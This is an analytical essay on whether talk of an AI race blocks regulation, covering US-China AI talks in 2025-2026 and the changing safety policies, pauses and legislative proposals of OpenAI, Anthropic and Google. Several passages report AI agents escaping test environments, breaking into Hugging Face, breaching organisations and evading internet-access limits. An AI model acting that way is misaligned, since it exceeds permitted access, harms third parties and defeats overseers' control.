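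Chinese leaders prefer to criticize racing to develop AI when they speak to foreigners. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't confidently accelerate. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Such proposals also suit China because it is behind in AI and wants access to foreign technology.

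China has imposed binding rules on its own AI companies, contrary to the claim that it never would. It did so before the US Congress passed any comparable law, and it accepted delays, such as the one to Baidu's chatbot in 2023, even though Chinese companies were well behind and had good reason to hurry.

American hawks can reply that China has never agreed to limit how powerful its models become, which is the restraint that matters most to those who fear Chinese superintelligence. That is fair, but much narrower than the claim politicians usually make. American officials can learn little from China's domestic record about whether Beijing would slow the development of frontier models. They can learn more from it about safety testing, where a common standard would require Chinese companies to do something they already know how to do.

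### Paris and the United Nations

In November 2023 the United States, China and Britain signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, in England. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 governments and international bodies signed a statement in favour of AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable. China was among them, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit is the clearest case of an American leader using the race as an argument against international rules. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. Yet the summit's statement was not binding, so signing it could not have slowed any American company. China also signed it, so the United States could not object that a rival was staying out. The race may explain why Vance disliked the tone of the meeting, but it is a weak reason for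 rejecting the statement.

Britain objected for nearly the opposite reasons. Its government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Starmer's office denied that it was following the Americans. Some observers doubted this because ministers were courting the new administration, but the government could have sincerely believed both that the text was vague and that quarrelling with Trump over it would be pointless.

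In September 2026 President Trump told the UN that he rejected any globalist scheme to control AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good". His objection to global bodies extends beyond AI. On his first day back in office, he began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, although there was no race with China in public health. He does support some international safeguards. In his 2025 speech to the UN, he offered to lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. Dislike of international organisations therefore explains his 2026 UN speech at least as well as the race with China does.

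### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

Trump agreed to AI talks with China, the country he says the United States must beat, in the same month as his UN speech. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but announced no agreement. Under Trump, the talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called these talks a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

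Xi then made a state visit to Washington. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up that channel and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

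Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, set out the aims of the talks before travelling to China in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

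It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th and that preparations were going ahead under the trade talks. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round had happened. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

The presidents did discuss AI in person when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump said the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with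 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Bessent was a little more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. This extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

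The new promise is vague and appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA points out. China's foreign ministry spoke of human control in general without mentioning limits on military systems, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article discusses what human involvement would require. A commander might approve an operation once and let software choose each target, or might have to confirm every strike. Both could count as human involvement, but they would lead to very different wars. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

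Military competition makes such a promise hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. He worries that commanders under pressure will rely on whatever the machine recommends. The pressure to decide quickly would exist even if no politician described AI as a race, because an army whose officers take ten minutes to approve a strike may lose to one that needs ten seconds.

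### Did race talk block agreement?

Talk of a race evidently didn't stop the two governments from negotiating. Trump used the slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" in September and agreed to the dialogue less than two weeks later. He also used the phrase "the two of us" when he announced the guardrails, as a player in an assurance game might. He had been rejecting rules that would bind only American companies, but he seems more open to rules that bind both countries.

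The change may have other causes. KJZZ connects his announcement with a run of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. His party had also just lost the midterms. If the outages persuaded him that AI could harm Americans directly, he would have seen more domestic benefit in regulation, and he could favour guardrails without trusting Xi any more than before.

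The race may have had more influence on what the talks cover. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A telephone line for incidents, shared testing methods and a human in the chain of command all leave each country free to develop AI as fast as it can. Neither government has publicly proposed a joint limit on the power of models or the pace of development. The framing theory predicts that such a limit would be dropped from consideration before anyone estimated its costs. The rival explanation also fits, because a limit on development would be far harder to verify than a telephone line, and two governments that have so far agreed on little about AI beyond general principles would sensibly start with easier measures.

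Several of the other obstacles are easy to document. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry later called such rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). The summit did not resolve the dispute over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also point to an unfinished tariff deal and changes in American politics.

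Chip controls result partly from the race framing, so they aren't a wholly separate obstacle. American officials restrict chips to stay ahead, Chinese officials take this as proof of hostility, and each side then trusts the other less, much as in Jervis's spiral. Bessent, who alleges that Chinese models have been used in cyberattacks, would say that the hostility came first. Someone who accepts his account will see the controls as a response to a real threat.

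Taiwan has divided China and the United States for decades. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of US arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised the island again in Shenzhen. The two governments have also placed their AI dialogue inside trade talks, which exposes it to disputes about tariffs and soybeans. A dispute over any of these issues could end the dialogue even if nobody described AI development as a race.

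American leaders used race talk when they rejected the Paris statement, but the statement would have required almost nothing of them, and their dislike of global institutions would probably have led them to reject it anyway. The talks with China have made modest progress while race talk has continued. Race talk probably has its strongest effect on proposals to slow down AI development, which neither side has yet made, and the private records that could confirm this won't be available for many years.

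Britain wants to try for a broader agreement. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has given AI its own cabinet minister and hopes to unite the largest economies around common standards when Britain chairs the G20. The Greek site enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, describes a government caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and increasingly grim warnings from AI laboratories. One person familiar with the discussions spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing". But Burnham would need both the United States and China to agree, and few people know what his pact would contain. His government will probably make no substantial announcement when it takes over the chair from Trump in Miami in December, and instead negotiate privately before a leaders' summit in Manchester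 the following November.

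## AI companies' own commitments and their 2026 calls for rules

AI companies cite competition in their safety policies as well as their lobbying letters. The policies are voluntary but more specific than speeches, because a company has to write down which precaution it would drop and when. Since 2018, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all weakened or dropped earlier promises, usually giving competition as a reason. In 2026, the heads of all three AI businesses called for a slower pace, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work.

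### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

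OpenAI promised to leave the race under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can leave it. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival met those conditions. It also wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have enough influence, so it had a reason to keep competing until a rival met them.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as a safeguard against racing. Euronews (2026) reported that the company left the clause out of its new principles in April 2026. The closest thing to an explanation was a blog post that month, in which Sam Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. That is a reason not to help one project win, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't stop competing.

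### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company could release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) described a new exception. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements on four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

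The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself.

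OpenAI added the exception just as its safeguards were about to become more important, and probably more expensive. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company wrote that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, and that this was about to change.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. It argued that some protections benefit society much less unless everyone applies them. For example, guarding a model against theft achieves little if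 thieves can steal an equally capable one from another company.

On the same day, Google dropped its promise not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the promise in its 2018 AI Principles, which it wrote after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google replaced the promise with broader commitments to human oversight and to ensuring that benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it.

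The theft argument doesn't apply to weapons. A Chinese company's willingness to build them would not make Google's refusal pointless, since Google could still have left the work to other American firms. But refusing lost Google business. Five months after the change, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The interest explanation fits this change better than the one in DeepMind's framework.

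### Anthropic's pause commitment

Of the AI companies, Anthropic went furthest in promising to pause development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original 2023 policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

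Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
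- There was "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements. RAND had described its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's point about the political climate suggests that race talk in Washington can weaken a company's voluntary promises as well as block laws. But the point is only the company's impression, and an unfavourable climate for new laws doesn't prevent a company from keeping a promise it has already made.

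Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It had put its third level of safeguards in place alone, at what it called reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first within months. Anthropic gave up an option because of what it expected others to do. Its fear may still have been justified, since the higher levels of safeguards would cost much more.

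The old promise was also less firm than it sounded. An Anthropic employee's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. The new policy still includes some promises that depend on rivals' behavior, such as Anthropic's aim to follow its industry recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, though the promise has little effect unless Anthropic can find out what its rivals are doing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz more harshly reads the policy as a commitment to safety only when Anthropic is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again".

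These exceptions now have some legal importance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them write most of it themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to that law and to the EU's code of practice. A developer whose published framework includes an exception for when rivals are careless could use it and still be following the framework.

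### What the staff asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI systems that automate AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to control its pace.

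In a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Gao used this external constraint claim to argue for coordination, while the White House uses much the same claim to argue for deregulation.

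Senior people signed the statement, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they didn't all want the same thing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools wouldn't be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to begin voluntarily before the government stepped in. The statement didn't ask for a slowdown or place a duty on anyone, which made it easier for people with different views to sign.

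### Amodei's three steps

The argument became more urgent that month, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On September 9, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI was calling for binding rules. Eighteen months earlier, the company had asked the White House for a purely voluntary partnership.

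Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" three days later. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* explains that he had opposed a slowdown in 2023, when he thought models were too weak to act coherently by themselves. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* reports that as recently as January 2026, Amodei had written that others would go ahead regardless. Amodei gave two reasons for his new position: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents could do. Neither reason concerns competitors. He had come to see AI as more dangerous, which in the game between two states means a higher *b*, the benefit of regulation at home.

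His plan has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
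3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei added the condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To protect their lead, he backed the chip controls and limits on copying models that Anthropic had already asked for, as well as better protection against theft.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his idea that competitors should review each other's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his July proposal for an industry standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Most of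 these statements required nothing of the people who made them. The promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit evaluators was more concrete, since outsiders can see whether the evaluators arrive.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If companies can hold back a dangerous model on their own, as he suggested, they have less need for an agreement. But delaying one product is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing research for a year.

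### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work during these months. Heath (2026) reported the first of OpenAI's pauses in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic announced its own in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
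| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident of its safeguards | An agent had got around limits on internet access |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

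OpenAI also dropped plans to release the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, after the new model did worse in safety tests. The company's September pause followed a training exercise in which an agent reached a public chatbot and exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). OpenAI said the pause hurt its ability to compete but doesn't appear to have given a figure.

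Anthropic postponed the training from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from building more capable models to safety and alignment, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Anthropic also introduced a trial rule that, for 14 days, nobody may use a new frontier model for research on its successor's capabilities.

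### What companies proposed in October and November

In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

The same month, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would have to test models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. To block it, the Commerce Department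 would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue such an order directly. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thought Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*). Anthropic's spokesperson defended the bill as a way to let the government block or deter dangerous deployments.

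On November 22, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits on capability until they could monitor AI behaviour better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely continuations, and GPT-4's to a choice between 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at about 0.7, or two continuations, but he hasn't said where the limit should be.

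As Exame points out, laboratories test on different data, and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Outsiders also can't check measurements that OpenAI makes on its private code. The proposal therefore gives each developer no way to see that the others are keeping to the limit, which is what an assurance game most needs.

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay with proposals for federal law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent testers would check models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026)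 quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most respects. This position is closer to Representative Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's own October draft.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed within hours. They proposed a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they became more confident about safety. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. They didn't mention government or explain who would enforce the limit, although OpenAI had called for mandatory rules in September.

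### Whether competition prevents a slowdown

These pauses show that competition doesn't make it impossible for a company to slow down alone. But everything in the table is compatible with the weaker claim that a company can't slow down by much or for long without losing its position.

Anthropic imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself and asked Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone, about four to six times as long. The gap suggests that the company will accept some competitive disadvantage, but only up to a point. Its six-week training delay puts the American lead over China at little risk, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, about five times as long. The delay is a greater risk to Anthropic's own position, because its American rivals are closer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, says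 Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. After its agents attacked another company, it had good reasons to stop that were unrelated to its rivals, such as avoiding lawsuits and a second attack. Other companies may also have been slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, with everyone driving slowly but no formal agreement to do so.

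Anthropic's November delay is a better test because no incident forced it. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready to train in November. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had already dismissed Amodei's first essay as marketing for the sale. Amodei says he will extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough by January. Extending it while Google moves ahead would be much stronger evidence that competition leaves companies some choice.

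Even a sincere pause doesn't replace a binding rule, because the company can end it at any time and rivals can't rely on it. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but in November it chose to delay training. It evidently wanted to decide for itself when to stop. A law would remove that discretion from every developer at once, so it would be useful to a company that would slow down if the others did.

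Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* offers a hopeful precedent and a discouraging one. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California helped keep research on recombinant DNA from getting ahead of safety. But Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. AI companies in 2026 look more like Boeing because they have rivals and must satisfy investors.

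### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Some critics think large AI companies ask for regulation because it would hurt their smaller competitors more. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argued that laboratories with large legal teams would write the rules and then "close the club", according to Freedom Bunker. Compliance can take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If it cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%.

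The usual reply is to exempt small companies. According to Baker Botts, the framework that Anthropic published in June would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The $50 million company would pay nothing, and a company just above the revenue threshold would spend 4%. Thresholds like these put most of the law's burden on the companies asking for it. In its scaling policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

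Exemptions only partly address the objection, because a general slowdown could also preserve the leaders' positions, depending on the rule. Under a common limit on capability, the leading company has to stop when it reaches the limit, and its competitors can catch up. It would be odd for an incumbent to want this, since it helps companies in second or third place. A law that overrides stricter state rules and makes it hard for the government to block a model is more obviously useful to a leader.

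The sceptical reading therefore fits Anthropic's October draft better than Amodei's November essay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November he was much angrier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the only federal bill it had promoted did none of what the essay proposed. He suggested writing the bill Amodei described to see whether Anthropic would support it.

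Others thought the November proposals were too weak, even if Anthropic was sincere. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that regulators don't know how to judge a model's future dangers, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The law would then protect incumbents from criticism more than from competitors.

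### A slowdown among democracies

Amodei still uses the race framing in his proposals for regulation. In November he called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But according to Mowshowitz, he also argued that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He wanted Congress to add three bills on chip controls to the annual defence bill. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei thinks a country can give up part of its lead for the sake of safety.

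Amodei's second step, however, depends on tighter chip controls working as well as Anthropic hopes, unless China joins the slowdown. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If American developers took that much longer and Chinese developers stayed seven months behind the original American schedule, China would reach those levels five to 17 months before the United States. Slower American progress would probably slow Chinese developers too, but nobody knows by how much. Anthropic estimates that tighter chip controls could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months, which is almost exactly the extra time Amodei wants.

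The controls also make China less likely to join. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September plan an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage Alberto quotes. The staff statement had asked for an international effort without putting democracies first, but Amodei would bring in authoritarian governments only as a third step, while American officials restricted their access to chips. A Chinese official who suspected that American talk of safety was a way to stay ahead would see the plan as evidence. The United States could give China more reason to agree by offering to relax the chip controls if China admitted the same embedded evaluators, but that would risk the lead that Amodei thinks makes a slowdown safe.
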